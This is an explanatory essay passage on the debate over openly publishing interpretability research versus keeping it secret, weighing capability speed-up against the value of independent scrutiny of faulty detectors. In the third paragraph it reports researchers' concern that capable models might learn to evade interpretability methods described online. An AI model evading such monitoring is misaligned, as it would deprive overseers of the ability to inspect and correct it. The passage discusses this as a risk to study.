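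Selective publication requires researchers to recognise a dangerous finding before they publish it. A reviewer of the induction-head research would have had to foresee that explaining how transformers copy text would help someone design a rival architecture. Keeping a finding private is also less useful when the researchers work for an AI developer, as many do, because it keeps the finding from competitors but not from colleagues who are building the next model.

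Secrecy would also slow the research. Nanda opposed it in 2023 because he wanted a large academic field, and he thought newcomers worried far too much about accidentally advancing AI. One person who replied to Soares compared interpretability tools with early cars, which users improved through many small changes. This person would accept AI progress running six months ahead in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

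Barez and colleagues accept that researchers should sometimes withhold details, and they want anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model to help the developer fix it before publishing. They also warn that capable models might learn to evade methods described online. But they don't think these dangers justify restricting the research in general, because openness lets other people repeat the work and find its errors.

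Secrecy can reduce the danger that interpretability research speeds up AI development, but it can also increase the danger that developers rely on faulty tools. Outsiders could challenge Goodfire's figures on readable neurons because the models were open and the method was public. In a closed network, fewer people could find such mistakes, and a developer might rely on a faulty detector for longer. Someone with the hard-alignment view may accept that risk to gain time. On the normal-technology view, the speed-up is not dangerous, so preventing it does not justify losing useful products and independent checks.
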